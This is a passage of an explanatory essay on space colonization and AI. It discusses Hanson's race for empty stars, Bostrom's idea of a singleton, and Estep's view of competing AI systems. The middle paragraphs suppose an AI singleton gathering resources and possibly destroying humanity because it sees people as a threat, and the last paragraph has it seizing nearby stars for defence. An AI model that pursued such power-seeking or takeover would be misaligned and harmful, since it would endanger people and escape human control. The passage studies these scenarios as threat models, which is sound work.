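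Someone would have to collect such a tax, but a probe that has left at a large fraction of the speed of light is nearly impossible to catch, so Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce rights to empty stars. The parties would therefore have to agree before the first launch. If goals were copied exactly, the parties could write the treaty into every probe's goals, and the probes' descendants would keep it without enforcement. Each party would still have to check the others' programs before launch, since a single line of probes that ignored the treaty could take every star the others left alone.

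A singleton could settle the matter more simply by ending the competition. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, uses the term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a government or a machine. He notes that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. One reason he gives for wanting a good one is that it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. But if a singleton had bad goals, there would be no competitor to replace it.

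Estep thinks a powerful AI without rivals might need only a modest defence. But he expects competing AI systems and the people who control them to keep gathering resources until someone has neutralized the local threats. A singleton would then keep using some resources to study and manage future risks. He thinks it could still destroy humanity, either because it regarded people as a threat or because its needs grew until they made the Earth uninhabitable.

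He treats the peaceful outcome as the default and suggests that people might do better to help AI systems merge into one than to live through a long struggle between them. That would be very risky, because the result would depend on the merged system's goals. Estep's argument removes security as a reason to expand, but a sculptor that wants as many statues as possible would still expand. Hard competition also makes it less likely that the surviving goals can be satisfied with limited resources, unless the winning lineage happens to have such goals.

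A singleton on one planet might also have rivals that it can't see. Suppose a civilization 1,000 light-years away starts to expand towards it at 90 per cent of the speed of light. The light from the launch arrives after 1,000 years and the first probes after about 1,111, which leaves about 111 years to prepare. At 99 per cent, the warning shrinks to about ten years. A cautious singleton might therefore settle the nearby stars early to gain warning and room to defend itself, even if it had no other use for them.
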